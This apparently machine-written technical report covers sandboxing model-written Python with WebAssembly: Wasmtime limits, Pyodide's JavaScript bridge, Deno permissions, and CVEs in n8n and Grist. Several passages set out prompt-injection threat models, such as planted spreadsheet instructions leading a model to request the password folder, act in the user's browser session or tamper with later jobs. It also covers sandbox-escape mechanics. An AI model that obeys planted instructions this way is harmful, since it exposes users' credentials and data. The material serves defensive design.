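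The researchers compared TOOLPRO with an agent that decides on each call separately. On three complex tasks involving searching, branching and changing several records, the average time fell from 30.16 to 17.91 seconds with TOOLPRO, and accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.93. On a fourth task, which used two services, the time fell from 52.68 to 24.54 seconds and accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.80. The client also sent 96.1% less data, mainly because it no longer repeated the instructions to the model at every step. Most results are averages of only five runs, so the accuracy figures are rough.

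Writing and compiling a program takes time, and compilation alone took more than five seconds. In a test with eight calls and a network delay of 1 millisecond, TOOLPRO's step-by-step mode took 14.50 seconds and the program took 15.51. With a delay of two seconds, the step-by-step mode took 30.50 seconds and the program took 17.51. TOOLPRO estimates which will be faster and uses that one.

These experiments measured speed and accuracy, not resistance to attack. A single function is easy to log and check, but it restricts the code only as much as the operations behind it do. For example, one benchmark task changes who can see a user's notes, and a hijacked program could use the same operation, correctly labelled WRITE, to make private notes public. The server could use the label to intervene, for instance by asking the user before any WRITE that publishes something.

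### Recording each directory

A coding agent needs files more than it needs web services, and it normally reaches them through a shell. A log of shell commands is a poor record of what the agent could have changed, because one short command can run a script that modifies thousands of files.

A prototype coding agent avoids this by having no shell. It can read and edit files through simple tools, compile Rust source into a WebAssembly module, and run the module in Wasmtime. By default, a module cannot access the network or any files. To give it access to files, the model has to name the directories when it asks to run the module, and that request is logged. In one run, the agent wrote a program to sort a list of fruit, and the log showed that the program had access to a single working folder.

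The agent therefore can't give a module access to a directory without leaving a record. Before the module runs, another program can read the request and reject any directory outside the project, without understanding the Rust code. This check is essential because the model chooses the directories. Planted instructions could cause it to request the folder that holds the user's passwords, and a log alone would only show this afterwards. Wasmtime's command line grants permission to write as well as read, so the record shows which directories a module could have changed, but not which files it did change.

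The file-editing tools and the compiler run outside WebAssembly, so they need their own limits. Rust source can make the compiler include the contents of another file, which the compiler reads with the host's permissions. Unless the operator also confines the compiler, a module could start with private data inside it even though its log entry lists no directories. This risk is easy to overlook because the compiler never runs the program it compiles.

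## Pyodide on a server: Python inside a JavaScript engine

A developer who uses Wasmtime starts with no host functions and adds the ones that the guest needs. Pyodide comes with a large set of host functions written in JavaScript, some of which let Python code call nearly anything that JavaScript can call. The JavaScript runtime and the permissions of its process therefore determine what the model's code can reach on a server.

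### How Emscripten turns CPython into Pyodide

Emscripten compiles C and C++ programs written for Linux so that they run in a JavaScript engine. It compiles CPython into a WebAssembly module that contains the interpreter, and generates JavaScript "glue code" that supplies the module's imports. Pyodide adds a bridge to JavaScript, an interface for starting the interpreter and installing packages, and tools for compiling native extensions, according to *PEP 818* (Chatham, 2025), a draft proposal for Python by one of Pyodide's maintainers. jsDelivr, a service that distributes JavaScript packages, received over a billion requests for Pyodide in 2025.

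When the spreadsheet program from the first section opens `sales.csv` in Pyodide, this happens:

1. The interpreter calls the C library's function for opening a file.
2. On Linux, that function would make a system call to the kernel. Emscripten's version calls an import instead, which leads to a JavaScript function in the glue code.
3. The JavaScript function reads the path from linear memory and looks it up in a file system that Emscripten keeps in memory.
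4. It returns a number that stands for the open file, as the kernel would have done.

By default, the program uses an in-memory file system, so the host has to copy the spreadsheet into it first. On Node.js, the host can also mount a real directory, which lets the program work directly with the files on disk.

Wasmtime has no JavaScript engine, so it can't run Pyodide. Willison quotes advice from October 2024 that Pyodide runs only in a browser or Node.js. To use Pyodide, a Python application on a server has to start a JavaScript runtime as a separate program, as Willison's application did with Deno.

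If Pyodide had only the glue code for system calls, it would be much like a Python interpreter compiled for WASI. The guest could call only a fixed list of functions, and the host could inspect each one.

### The JavaScript bridge

Python programs on Linux reach files and the network through the C library, but in a browser they can do so only through JavaScript. Chatham compares the bridge between Python and JavaScript to Python's `os` module, which gives programs access to the operating system. At a meeting of Python's core developers, Chatham explained that Python needs this bridge to make web requests and to run an event loop, which lets a program wait for several slow operations at once (Python Software Foundation, 2025).

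This harmless example asks JavaScript for the time:

```python
from js import Date
print(Date.now())
```

The first line looks up `Date` in JavaScript's global scope, the collection of objects that every script can use. Python has no equivalent, so Pyodide leaves the object in JavaScript, records it in a table and gives Python a proxy, a small object that passes requests on to the original. The second line uses the proxy to find and call the function `now`, which runs in JavaScript and returns the number of milliseconds since 1970, about 1.8 trillion. Pyodide converts whole numbers below 2^53 to ordinary Python integers, so the program can print the result.

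Pyodide's *Type translations* distinguishes this kind of proxy from conversion, in which the bridge makes an equivalent value in the other language. The bridge converts text and numbers, but passes a Python list to JavaScript as a proxy. If it copied the list, a JavaScript function meant to sort the original would sort only the copy.

The table of JavaScript objects resembles the table of open files that a WASI runtime keeps for each guest, because in both cases the guest holds only a reference and the host performs the operation. But a WASI file handle allows a short list of operations, such as reading and writing, each of which the host can check against the permissions it granted, while a JavaScript proxy allows whatever the object behind it allows. Looking up a property can return another object with its own properties and functions, so a guest that starts with one object may be able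 to reach many more.

The bridge also includes a function that runs text as JavaScript. Chatham's specification defines this function as JavaScript's own `eval`. The model's Python code can pass text to it, so an unrestricted bridge brings back the danger of running a model's text with `eval` on the server.

The bridge can also waste memory. Python and JavaScript each free unused objects, but neither can track all the references that the other holds. If a Python object refers to a JavaScript object that refers back to it, neither language will ever free the pair. Chatham tested a loop that repeatedly passed a 4 MB image to JavaScript. With Pyodide's rule of releasing such objects as soon as the call ends, the program's memory use stayed at 57 MB. When the program relied on JavaScript's automatic clean-up instead, its memory use grew over several minutes to the 4 GB maximum and it failed.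 A server can keep such leaks from building up by starting a new process for each job.

### In the user's browser

JavaScript on a web page can't open the visitor's files or start other programs. The browser enforces these restrictions from outside, and they also apply to Python that reaches JavaScript through Pyodide. The *Security Model* of panel-live, a tool for putting editable Python code on web pages, adds that the in-memory file system disappears when the user closes the page.

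NVIDIA's proposal to run model-written code in the browser relies on this protection. The server puts the model's Python into a web page with instructions for loading Pyodide, and the user's browser runs the code and draws the chart. Malicious code from the model may stop because Pyodide lacks a library it needs, or it may run inside the browser's sandbox.

The user's data on the page is less safe than the server. Browsers keep websites apart from one another, but they don't separate a page's Python from its other scripts. If the page belongs to an application the user has logged in to, the model's code may be able to read what the page displays or send requests in the user's name. Instructions planted in a spreadsheet could lead the model to write code that does this. The developer can avoid this by running Pyodide in a frame from a separate web address that has no access to the login, and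 by limiting which addresses the frame can contact. The application also shouldn't trust results from the browser, because the user controls the browser and can change the results.

### On Node.js

Node.js lets JavaScript read files, contact other computers and start programs, because web servers need to do these things. According to Node.js' security policy, code inherits all the privileges of the user account that runs it. Through the bridge, the model's Python inherits them too. It can read the server's passwords if the account can, and only the kernel's normal rules for that account limit what it can do.

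Node.js also has a permission system, which can restrict files, the network and the starting of other programs. Node.js' *Permissions* describes it as a "seat belt" for trusted code and warns that malicious code can bypass it, so it isn't a replacement for Deno's. It can stop a careless script from overwriting the wrong file. But a service that runs strangers' programs, or a model's programs after the model has read strangers' data, needs protection against deliberate attacks, which Node.js doesn't offer. This matters more than the missing list of network addresses that Willison noticed.

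To avoid the bridge, a developer could instead run a Python interpreter compiled for WASI in Node.js. But according to Node.js' security policy, its WASI module lacks some of the file protections found in other runtimes, so a runtime such as Wasmtime would be a better choice.

### On Deno

Deno denies access to files, the network, environment variables and other programs unless the operator grants it. These restrictions apply to JavaScript, so they also apply to Python code that calls JavaScript through the bridge. But according to Deno's security documentation, all code on the same thread has the same permissions, so if the script that starts Pyodide can read a file, the model's code can read it too. The operator therefore has to choose permissions for the least trusted code in the process.

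This table compares the permissions. The limits come from Deno's reference page, and the uses are those of a typical Pyodide service.

| Permission | Why a Pyodide service might want it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | To load the interpreter and its packages | Everything in the permitted directories, including the targets of most symbolic links there |
| Write files | To save downloaded packages or results | Changes to files that a later job may load |
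| Network | To download packages during a job | Sending any data to a permitted address |
| Import code | To load more JavaScript | New code from the permitted hosts |
| Environment variables | To read settings | Any password stored in a permitted variable |
| System information | Rarely useful | Details such as the machine's name and network interfaces |
| Start other programs | Not needed | Almost everything, because the new program doesn't inherit Deno's limits |
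| Load native libraries | Not needed | Almost everything, because machine code can call the kernel directly |

If the operator downloads all the packages in advance, the service can run with no permission except read access to Pyodide's own directory. The host can pass in the spreadsheet as part of the request and receive the answer as text, so the job doesn't need write permission. The permitted directory should contain only files that the operator would be willing to show to a hostile user. It should also have no symbolic links that lead outside it, because Deno checks a link's location but not its target, except for a few sensitive system paths.

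The script can also give up permissions while it runs. It could load Pyodide and every package the job needs, then revoke its read permission before passing the model's code to the interpreter. If code later requests access that needs a revoked permission, Deno asks the user whether to allow it. On a server, the operator should turn these prompts off so that Deno rejects the request immediately.

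Network permission needs particular care because hosts often grant it so that Pyodide can download a package on first use, and the program then keeps it for the whole job. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Run-Python package* (2026) records that one retired Pyodide service had Deno settings that let Python code reach other services on the same machine. The sandbox had suitable controls, but the operator had made the settings too permissive.

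Even without network permission, Deno can fetch code from seven public hosts, including GitHub's file servers, and from the npm package registry when it loads a program. Its documentation is inconsistent about whether running code can also import from those hosts without further permission. An operator can prevent both by telling Deno to use only code it has already downloaded.

Programs can use disk space even without permission to write files, because Deno itself stores caches and some application data on disk. Separate runs of the same application can share this data. On a service with several customers, one customer's program might therefore fill the disk or leave data for the next customer's program to find. Giving each job its own temporary storage and deleting it afterwards prevents jobs from sharing data, and limiting the size of that storage keeps a job from filling the disk.

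Deno enforces its permissions within its own process, without help from the operating system. A flaw in those checks, or in V8, could give the guest all the rights of the process. For untrusted code, Deno recommends using three further layers together: a separate worker thread with fewer permissions, operating system restrictions, and a virtual machine or similar sandbox. An operator who follows this advice has to set up the stronger isolation that Pyodide seemed to make unnecessary.

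### Two products that relied on Pyodide

n8n is an open-source platform for automating work. Users build workflows out of steps, and one kind of step runs Python, which n8n used to do with Pyodide. MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* (2025), the official record of CVE-2025-68668, describes a way past that sandbox. Anyone who could log in and edit workflows could run commands on the server with the same rights as n8n itself. The flaw affected every version from 1.0.0 until 2.0.0 and has a score of 9.9 out of 10.

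Requiring an account did little to limit the danger on a server shared by several teams. An automation platform usually holds passwords for the services it connects, so an employee allowed to edit one workflow might have gained access to everyone's passwords. A model that wrote a workflow's Python after reading hostile data could have gained the same access.

n8n replaced Pyodide instead of repairing its use of it. Its advisory, which Corgea's page of the same title reproduces, explains that version 1.111.0 added a separate runner for native Python as an option, with what n8n considers a more secure form of isolation. The runner became the default in version 2.0.0. Users who couldn't update could switch to the runner in versions that had it, turn off Python, or remove the code step altogether.

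Grist is spreadsheet software that uses Python as its formula language. When someone opens a Grist document, the server runs the formulas in it, so a document from a stranger can run that stranger's code on the server. Grist lets the operator choose among several sandboxes, which included Pyodide on Node.js. MITRE's *pyodide sandbox option is insecure* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-24002, was published on 22 January 2026 with a severity score of 9.1. A malicious document could start any program on the server because, according to the record, "pyodide on node does not have a useful sandbox barrier".

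Grist kept Pyodide but has run it under Deno since version 1.7.9. Only operators who had chosen the Pyodide option were affected, and those who couldn't update could switch to Grist's existing gVisor-based sandbox.

A member of Grist's team had expressed doubts about Pyodide's security before the flaw became public. In the Grist forum discussion *What is best suited as sandbox, between GVisor and Pyodide?*, the team member called Pyodide's level of security "a bit of a question mark" and pointed out that it had not been designed for sandboxing on servers. But Pyodide was easier to install, the team member said, while gVisor needed a patch to run inside Docker, a popular container system, and the patch removed some of gVisor's protection.

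In both products, the surrounding JavaScript could already do what the attacker wanted, so the guest didn't have to break WebAssembly's memory protection. Neither record describes a compiler error or an access outside linear memory, so a perfect WebAssembly compiler would have made no difference.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, assessed both flaws on the day their records appeared and listed no known exploitation. That is weak evidence that nobody exploited them before publication, but it doesn't cover whether servers still running the old versions were attacked later.

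The problem extends beyond these two companies' products. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports that Vladimir Tokarev and Saar Pearl of the security company Cyera found seven Pyodide products whose Python-level restrictions did not fully isolate untrusted code from the host.

### Can a developer remove the bridge?

The simplest defence is to stop Python code from importing the bridge. This is easy to add and prevents accidental use, but it is weak against an attacker because the check runs in the same interpreter as the hostile code. Python lets programs inspect and change much of the interpreter while it runs, so it is hard to stop a program from tampering with the rules meant to restrict it. The Cyera findings suggest that several teams independently underestimated this difficulty.

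Pyodide's own code also needs the bridge. Its event loop uses a JavaScript timer, and Python libraries that make web requests send them through JavaScript. A developer who blocks the bridge for the model's code but leaves it working for these libraries has to make sure the model's code can't use them to reach the bridge.

Another approach is to remove dangerous functions from JavaScript before Python starts. This puts the restriction outside the Python interpreter, which is an improvement, but the list of functions has to be complete, and it changes as Node.js and Pyodide change. The Node.js documentation lists ten kinds of feature that its permission system has to restrict, and a developer making a list by hand could easily overlook some of them, such as mounting a virtual file system. In June 2026 the Pyodide project announced experimental support for network sockets in Node.js, which is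 useful for trusted programs but is another feature to check before running untrusted code.

A developer could also build the interpreter without the bridge. CPython has included basic support for Emscripten since 2022, when Christian Heimes contributed it, and Chatham's proposal to add the bridge is still a draft. Python code in this interpreter could call only the functions in the glue code, a much smaller set to examine. The interpreter could still calculate the five best-selling products if the developer could compile pandas for it. But the developer would have to maintain the build and test every library with it, since Pyodide's own packages may depend on the bridge. A developer willing to do this might prefer a WASI interpreter in Wasmtime, which needs no JavaScript but runs fewer Python libraries.

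The most dependable approach is to leave the bridge in place and sandbox the whole JavaScript process. The operator assumes that the model's code can do anything the process can do, and so gives the process very little access. Grist took this approach when it moved to Deno, and running Node.js inside a container or microVM would be another way to do it.

This changes how the application should use the process:

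- **One user per process.** Two customers' interpreters in the same thread share one set of JavaScript objects, so neither can rely on Pyodide to hide its data from the other.
- **No secrets in the starting script.** A password in a JavaScript variable may be as easy to reach as one in a Python variable.
- **No trust in the reply.** Hostile Python may be able to alter the script that reports the result. The application should check the reply as it would check any other output from the guest, and an error code or a log that comes from the same process is no better evidence.

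WebAssembly adds little containment in this arrangement. It still confines accidental memory errors in NumPy to linear memory, which makes them less likely to damage the JavaScript engine. The operator mainly gets a convenient package of Python and its scientific libraries, and relies on Deno or the operating system for security.

Deno is now harder to justify as a long-term choice. Grist adopted it in January 2026, nine months before Deno's makers announced that they would stop working on it. Others may continue the project, since its code is open source. *Deno is joining Cloudflare* (Willison, 2026) quotes a comment by Ryan Dahl, who created both Node.js and Deno. He explained that compatibility had forced Deno to behave like Node.js, and that small gains in speed, convenience or security did not justify a second version. For anyone containing hostile Python, however, Deno's security advantage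 over Node.js was the main reason to choose it. A service built on Deno now needs either a successor that keeps receiving fixes or an outer sandbox strong enough to contain code running in Node.js.

### What Pyodide's developers promise

Chatham's proposal covers security in one sentence, which describes the platform as "one of the few fully sandboxed platforms that Python can run on". That description is fair for a browser but misleading for Node.js, where the same bridge gives Python the rights of the server process. The proposal notes that the objects Python can reach depend on the JavaScript runtime, but it doesn't apply this point to security.

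The Grist team member was confused by the Pyodide developers' discussion of whether Pyodide was safe to use as a sandbox on a server. Operators should therefore not assume that "sandboxed" means safe on a server. Wasmtime's developers treat a sandbox escape as a vulnerability and fix it. In Pyodide, calling a JavaScript function from Python is a documented feature, so the project may have nothing to fix. Responsibility then falls on whoever chose the host, and both n8n and Grist had to make the repairs in their own products.

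The distinction between Pyodide and ordinary Python may also become less useful. If the core developers accept Chatham's proposal, which targets Python 3.16, CPython's own Emscripten build will include the core of the bridge under the name `jstypes`. Operators who chose that build because it lacked the bridge would need to check for the bridge when they upgrade.

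## Limits on time and memory, start-up cost and saved state

Even without access to files, the network or JavaScript, a guest can loop forever or fill the server's memory. WebAssembly doesn't prevent either, so the host has to set limits. These limits also have to suit the way a service runs Python, since an interpreter can take seconds to start and an agent may keep using the same one.

### Stopping an endless loop

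A running guest occupies a thread, and the host can do nothing on that thread until the guest returns or calls a host function. Wasmtime therefore compiles extra checks into the guest's code. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes two kinds of check, fuel and epochs. With either, the host can choose to stop the guest with a trap or to pause it and then decide whether it may continue. Pausing lets many guests take turns on a few threads.

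Fuel is an allowance that the guest uses up as its instructions run. The host might grant 10,000 units, and the guest stops when they run out. According to the documentation of Crabbox, a project that measures programs this way, most instructions use one unit and a few structural ones use none. The source code of the Bytecode Alliance's Wasmtime also has a setting for how much fuel each kind of instruction uses. The same program with the same inputs and the same fuel always stops at the same place, which helps developers reproduce failures.

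Counting instructions slows the guest down. In a Wasmtime issue from about 2022, the developer pepyakin measured a slowdown of 15–40%. It is also hard to choose a sensible budget for Python, because one line of Python makes the interpreter run a large and variable number of WebAssembly instructions, and that number can change with a new build of the interpreter.

Epoch interruption uses a clock instead. The host keeps a counter, the epoch, and a separate thread adds one to it at regular intervals. Each guest has a deadline, and its code compares the counter with the deadline whenever it enters a function or finishes a pass through a loop. If the counter goes up every 10 milliseconds, a ten-second limit is 1,000 ticks. Wasmtime's developers put the slowdown at around 10%. But the same program may stop at a different place each time, or finish on one run and not on the next. On a busy server,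 the program executes fewer instructions before the deadline.

For a service that runs an agent's Python, epochs are usually the better choice because the operator cares about how long the user waits, not the exact instruction at which the code stops. The operator has to decide before compiling the interpreter. In a discussion archived by the Bytecode Alliance, Chris Fallin explained that Wasmtime can't add the checks later, so an interpreter compiled without them and stored on disk has no time limit.

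Some single instructions run for a long time, and a check at the end of a loop can't interrupt them. The Bytecode Alliance archived a report of a module of a few lines that took about two seconds to instantiate because it created an array of 171 million items. Wasmtime's limits worked during instantiation because the developers had been adding checks inside such instructions. For example, *Consume fuel in `array.new_default`* (Crichton, 2025) added a check to an instruction that fills a new array.

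Those inner checks introduced a flaw in Wasmtime 46 and 47. A host could interrupt a guest halfway through copying memory or enlarging a table and then continue with the half-finished result, which could crash the host or corrupt memory. RustSec's *Preemption and traps during bulk operations enable breaking internal VM state* (2026) scores the flaw only 2 out of 10 and lists fixes in 46.0.2 and 47.0.3. According to stack.watch, the flaw did not affect hosts that discarded the guest's store (Wasmtime's record of everything that belongs to one guest) after each timeout. Discarding the store adds little overhead, and a program that has just run out of time is a poor candidate for reuse anyway.

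From version 47.0.0, a bug in Wasmtime let a guest make the runtime discard its count of fuel already spent, so the guest could run far longer than its budget allowed. Versions 48.0.3 and 49.0.1 fix the bug. To protect against similar bugs in future, an operator can run guests in a separate process and have another program kill that process if it runs too long.

### Capping memory

A guest must request more linear memory from the runtime, so the host can refuse any request above a cap. A refused request normally returns an error to the interpreter instead of causing a trap, and the interpreter then raises Python's `MemoryError`.

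The *Features* page of an Erlang library that embeds Wasmtime 48 lists a default limit of 256 MB of memory per guest, as well as limits on tables, table entries and instances. Tables need their own limit because the runtime stores them outside linear memory. At 8 bytes an entry, a table with 100 million entries takes up 800 MB that doesn't count toward the memory limit.

Willison's example of a program that must not crash his application is a loop that keeps lengthening a string:

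```python
s = ""
while True:
    s += "longer string"
```

Suppose the host allows a program 256 MB of memory and ten seconds, and the program runs a loop that adds 13 bytes to a string on each pass. If the interpreter can extend the string in place, as CPython often does inside a function, the string fills the memory after about 20 million passes, and the program probably fails with a `MemoryError` within seconds.

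If the interpreter has to copy the whole string on each pass, the old and new strings must both fit in memory, so the string can't get much beyond 128 MB. Reaching that size requires almost 10 million passes and about 630 terabytes of copying, which would take more than 17 hours at 10 GB per second. At that rate, the string is only about 1.6 MB long when the time limit stops the program after ten seconds.

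The host therefore needs both limits even for this loop. It also needs the time limit in the first case if the program catches the `MemoryError`, discards the string and starts again, because this can repeat forever without exceeding the memory cap. Capping each guest's memory doesn't cap the server's total use. Two hundred guests with 256 MB each can use 51 GB, so the operator also has to limit how many run at once.

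### Time and memory in host functions

Neither fuel nor epochs can stop a host function. The guest uses no fuel while a host function runs. The epoch counter keeps rising, but the guest's code can't check it until the host function returns. If a program with a ten-second limit calls a fetch function that waits ten minutes for a slow website, the program runs for ten minutes. The host therefore needs timeouts for functions that wait and input size limits for functions that calculate.

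Wasmtime's own host functions have lacked such limits. One WASI function lets a guest wait for several events at once. Until October 2026, a guest could pass a very long list of events to an older version of this function, and the host would process them all without checking the guest's fuel.

Host functions can also use memory that the guest's cap doesn't cover, because the host often makes its own copy of what the guest sends. In February 2026 Wasmtime's developers added several limits on this, which GitLab lists in its copy of the advisory. One of them, hostcall fuel, limits how much data a guest may copy to the host in a single call, and the allowance resets with each call. Despite its name, it doesn't limit instructions or time.

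On the older release lines, the new limits do little by default. Crichton explained that the developers had set them very high, at 2 GiB for example, so that existing programs would keep working. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026), the limits are on by default from Wasmtime 42. An operator who stays on the 36 line for its long support has to set lower values by hand.

Counting the data correctly has been difficult. The same value can take up more space in the host than in the guest, so Crichton (2026), in *Adjust fuel consumption of maps*, changed one of the calculations to use the host's size. That month the Bytecode Alliance also recorded a change that extended hostcall fuel to streams between guests. Two later flaws show how much was still uncounted:

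- When a host read a guest's results through one of Wasmtime's more flexible interfaces, the results could take up at least 100 times as much memory as Wasmtime had counted. An allowance of 100 MB could thus become 10 GB. The fixes came in 36.0.16, 48.0.3 and 49.0.1.
- In WASI 0.3, a guest that wrote to a file or a web request could decide how much memory the host set aside for the data. RustSec's *Guest controlled-size host heap allocation through WASIp3 streams* scores this 6.9 and gives 46.0.3 and 47.0.4 as the fixed versions.

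OffSeq records another Wasmtime flaw, dated 4 December 2026. Lists of zero-size values consumed no hostcall fuel, and a guest could use them to stall the host. A value needs no storage if its type has only one possible value. Wasmtime deducts fuel for memory, so a list of four billion such values would presumably use none, but the host would still have to go through the items one by one. At 10 nanoseconds each, that would take 40 seconds, during which the guest's own time limit has no effect.

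The flaw is rated low severity, which seems fair because it exposes no data. It matters more to a service that runs many customers' guests in one process, because a stalled thread may delay all of them. Hosts that run Python as a plain module with WASI 0.1 are probably unaffected, because lists of this kind are part of the Component Model.

### Stopping Pyodide

Pyodide can't use Wasmtime's fuel or epochs because it runs in V8. Python code also blocks its JavaScript thread while it runs, so a timer on that thread can't fire. The host has to put Pyodide in a worker (a separate JavaScript thread) or a separate process, and control it from outside.

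The gentler way to stop a program is to interrupt it. The host writes a number to a small piece of memory that it shares with the worker. The Python interpreter checks this memory from time to time and, when it finds the number, raises `KeyboardInterrupt`, as if somebody had pressed Ctrl+C. The program's variables stay in memory, so a user can cancel one slow calculation and continue working.

An interrupt takes effect only when the Python interpreter checks for it. A long operation inside NumPy's C code may finish before the next check, and a call to JavaScript can also delay the check. Python code can also catch `KeyboardInterrupt` and continue, sometimes by accident, because a bare `except:` catches every exception. The host should therefore wait a second or two after an interrupt and then end the worker.

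Terminating a worker stops the code even if Python doesn't respond to an interrupt, but the variables are lost. Workers also share one process, so a guest that exhausts the process's memory can bring down the others. Limiting V8's heap for JavaScript objects doesn't prevent this, because V8 allocates WebAssembly's linear memory separately. For untrusted code, the dependable arrangement is to run each job in its own process, with a memory limit set by the operating system and an external timer that kills the process.

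### From a file to a ready interpreter

Starting a new process for each job would cost little if Python started instantly. It has to go through five steps:

1. **Loading.** The runtime reads the interpreter's module from disk or the network.
2. **Compiling.** The runtime translates the module into machine code. A Wasmtime host can do this once and keep the result.
3. **Creating an instance.** The runtime sets up linear memory and tables and connects the imports.
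4. **Starting the interpreter.** CPython creates its built-in objects and loads parts of its standard library.
5. **Importing libraries.** Python runs the setup code of every package that the program uses.

A start-up time measured on an empty instance covers only the third step. It can be very short, but the guest can't run Python yet, so it isn't a useful estimate of how long an agent waits.

Cloudflare runs customers' programs in data centres around the world, and its Python Workers service runs Pyodide in V8. *Python Workers redux* reports that a program importing three common packages for web services (FastAPI, HTTPX and Pydantic) takes around 10 seconds to start without a saved copy of its memory. Restoring a saved copy reduced the full start-up time to an average of 1.027 seconds. *Python cold start improvements* announced the change on 8 December 2025.

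Cloudflare measured this on its own service and doesn't name the processor, so the tenfold improvement is more informative than the absolute times. It doesn't say how much of the 10 seconds went to the interpreter and how much to the packages, but it does say that many popular packages take several seconds to load. These results don't transfer to CPython or MicroPython in Wasmtime, which use a different runtime and usually fewer libraries. An operator has to time those with the actual interpreter and imports, stopping when the first line of the model's code runs.

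A ten-second start-up is a long wait for a chat user whose question needs three lines of pandas. To reduce the wait, the operator can start some interpreters in advance, keep one open for each conversation, or restore a snapshot as Cloudflare does.

### Keeping one interpreter waiting

An agent often works in several steps, such as loading data, looking at the columns and then calculating something, and it is wasteful to reload the data at each step. Willison wanted variables and functions to persist between calls in micropython-wasm, his package that runs MicroPython in Wasmtime. But the interpreter he had compiled had only one entry point, which started the interpreter, ran some code and shut it down.

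Willison got round this with a host function. The interpreter starts once and runs a small loop in Python. The loop calls the host function to get the next piece of code, and the function doesn't return until there is some. The loop then runs the code, sends back the output and calls the function again. The host runs the interpreter in its own thread and passes it code through a queue. If the first piece of code sets `x` to 10 and the second adds 5 to it, a third can print 15.

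This needs no change to MicroPython or to WebAssembly, but it affects the limits. The guest spends most of its time waiting inside a host function. The host has to set a new epoch deadline for each piece of code, because a single deadline for the whole session could expire while a user stopped to read an answer. A Python exception leaves the session intact, but a trap ends it, and the agent then has to rebuild its variables.

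Each idle session also keeps using memory. A thousand open conversations at 100 MB each take up 100 GB, mostly for users who have left, so a service has to close idle sessions or save their state elsewhere.

Willison released an alpha version of micropython-wasm in June 2026. A coding agent wrote the first prototype from his instructions, and he asks whether anyone should trust a sandbox made this way. Wasmtime does most of the confining, so the host functions and the code that sets the limits need the closest reading.

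### Restoring a snapshot

According to Cloudflare's documentation, when a customer deploys a Python program, the service starts Pyodide in a new V8 isolate (a separate set of JavaScript objects), runs the program's imports and other top-level code, and saves a copy of the linear memory. Later starts load this copy and skip the interpreter's start-up and the imports. WebAssembly makes this fairly easy because linear memory is one block of bytes that holds nearly all of Python's state, and addresses inside the block stay valid wherever the runtime puts it.

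The table of functions lies outside the block and grows when Python loads a native extension such as NumPy's. Cloudflare records the order in which the extensions load and where each one goes, then loads them again in exactly the same way when it restores the snapshot. A program that uses pandas would therefore probably gain less from the snapshot than one made of pure Python packages. The table of JavaScript objects that Python refers to is also outside the block. Cloudflare records how Python reached each object from JavaScript's global scope and looks it up again. If it can't find an object this way, it refuses to deploy the program.

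Snapshots can also make random numbers repeat. A generator produces its numbers from a starting value, the seed, and if a snapshot preserved the seed, every copy would produce the same "random" passwords. Cloudflare blocks Python's generators until it has taken the snapshot, and reseeds them after each restore. It can't do the same for the seed that Python uses to arrange its dictionaries, which stays fixed for each deployed program. That seed makes it hard for outsiders to choose keys that slow a dictionary down, so fixing it weakens a minor defence.

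An agent service could take one snapshot with its usual libraries loaded and restore it for every job. It must not load passwords or a customer's data before taking the snapshot, because every job would receive a copy.

### Reuse between users

A waiting interpreter keeps everything that earlier code left behind. If a service gives it to a second customer, that customer's program may find the first one's variables and files. The host can't reliably clean an interpreter after hostile code has run in it. Deleting the variables is not enough, because Python code can also change the libraries. A hostile program could replace the function that reads spreadsheets with one that also keeps a copy of the data, and the next customer's program would call it and appear to work normally.

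Restoring a clean snapshot avoids this, because the new guest starts from memory that no customer's code has touched. The runtime still has to clear whatever it reuses between guests, as the leak between Wasmtime's pooled guests showed. State can also persist on Cloudflare's service, which sends new requests to programs that are already running whenever it can. Each program belongs to one customer, but its requests may come from many users, so a developer who passes model-written code to such a program can't assume that each request gets a fresh interpreter.

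A long session can also harm a single user. If a spreadsheet the session reads on Monday contains planted instructions, the code the model writes in response can alter functions that the same session uses on a confidential file on Tuesday. Starting a new interpreter for each task prevents this, as long as the host carries over only plain data, such as a table of results, and not Python objects or code.

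## Which Python programs and libraries run in WebAssembly

A model's program can fail in a WebAssembly sandbox even if it stays within every limit and does nothing forbidden. Models are trained on Python code written for ordinary computers, where one command installs almost any library and a script can start other programs. In WebAssembly, a library may not exist in a form the interpreter can load, or it may need something that only an operating system provides.

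### Pure Python and native extensions

Python packages usually come as wheels, which are zip archives whose file names give the Python version and platform they fit. A wheel ending in `py3-none-any` holds only Python source, which any interpreter can read. Pyodide's *Platform Tags & Compatibility* says such wheels install in every Pyodide version, though the code may still fail when it runs, for example if it tries to start a thread.

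Many popular libraries also have native extensions, parts written in C, C++, Fortran or Rust. NumPy's Linux wheel contains machine code for one family of processors, which a WebAssembly runtime can't execute. Somebody has to compile the source again as WebAssembly, and the result has to agree with the interpreter on details such as how Python objects are laid out in memory. A wheel's name shows how exact the match must be:

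`numpy-2.2.0-cp314-cp314-pyemscripten_2026_0_wasm32.whl`

Here `cp314` means CPython 3.14, and `pyemscripten_2026_0` is a version of the Pyodide platform that requires Emscripten 5.0.3. Pyodide can't load a wheel built for the previous year's platform. *PEP 783* is the standard that defines these names. In the forum discussion of it, its author explained that Emscripten doesn't guarantee compatibility even between patch releases, so versions 5.0.1 and 5.0.2 are in principle unrelated platforms.

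Recompiling a C extension for WebAssembly isn't always enough to make it work. Many extensions define functions that take one argument or none, but the interpreter calls them with two. Ordinary processors ignore the extra arguments, but WebAssembly checks the function's type on indirect calls, so the same call would trap. CPython avoids this by looking up the function's real type and passing only the arguments it accepts, as Chatham (2025) explains in *PEP 776*. An earlier fix sent these calls through JavaScript, which was slower.

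### Two installations

In June 2026 Willison packaged Luau, a small programming language written in C++, for Pyodide. Willison (2026), in *Publishing WASM wheels to PyPI for use with Pyodide*, gives the commands that install it:

```python
import micropip
await micropip.install("luau-wasm")
```

The installation goes like this:

1. `micropip`, Pyodide's installer, looks up the package's wheels on PyPI.
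2. It finds one tagged `cp314-cp314-pyemscripten_2026_0_wasm32`, which matches the running interpreter, and downloads the 276 KB file.
3. It unpacks the wheel into the in-memory file system.
4. Pyodide loads the extension, itself a WebAssembly module, and connects it to the interpreter's memory and functions.

After that, `import luau_wasm` works as it would on a laptop. In a browser, Pyodide repeats these steps every time it starts.

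An older report, *Cannot piplite.install vtk*, shows the same installer failing on VTK, a C++ toolkit for 3D graphics. The installer stopped with the message "Can't find a pure Python 3 wheel for 'vtk'" because nobody had published a build of VTK for this target. A model that reads the message may try another version or another install command, but neither can help.

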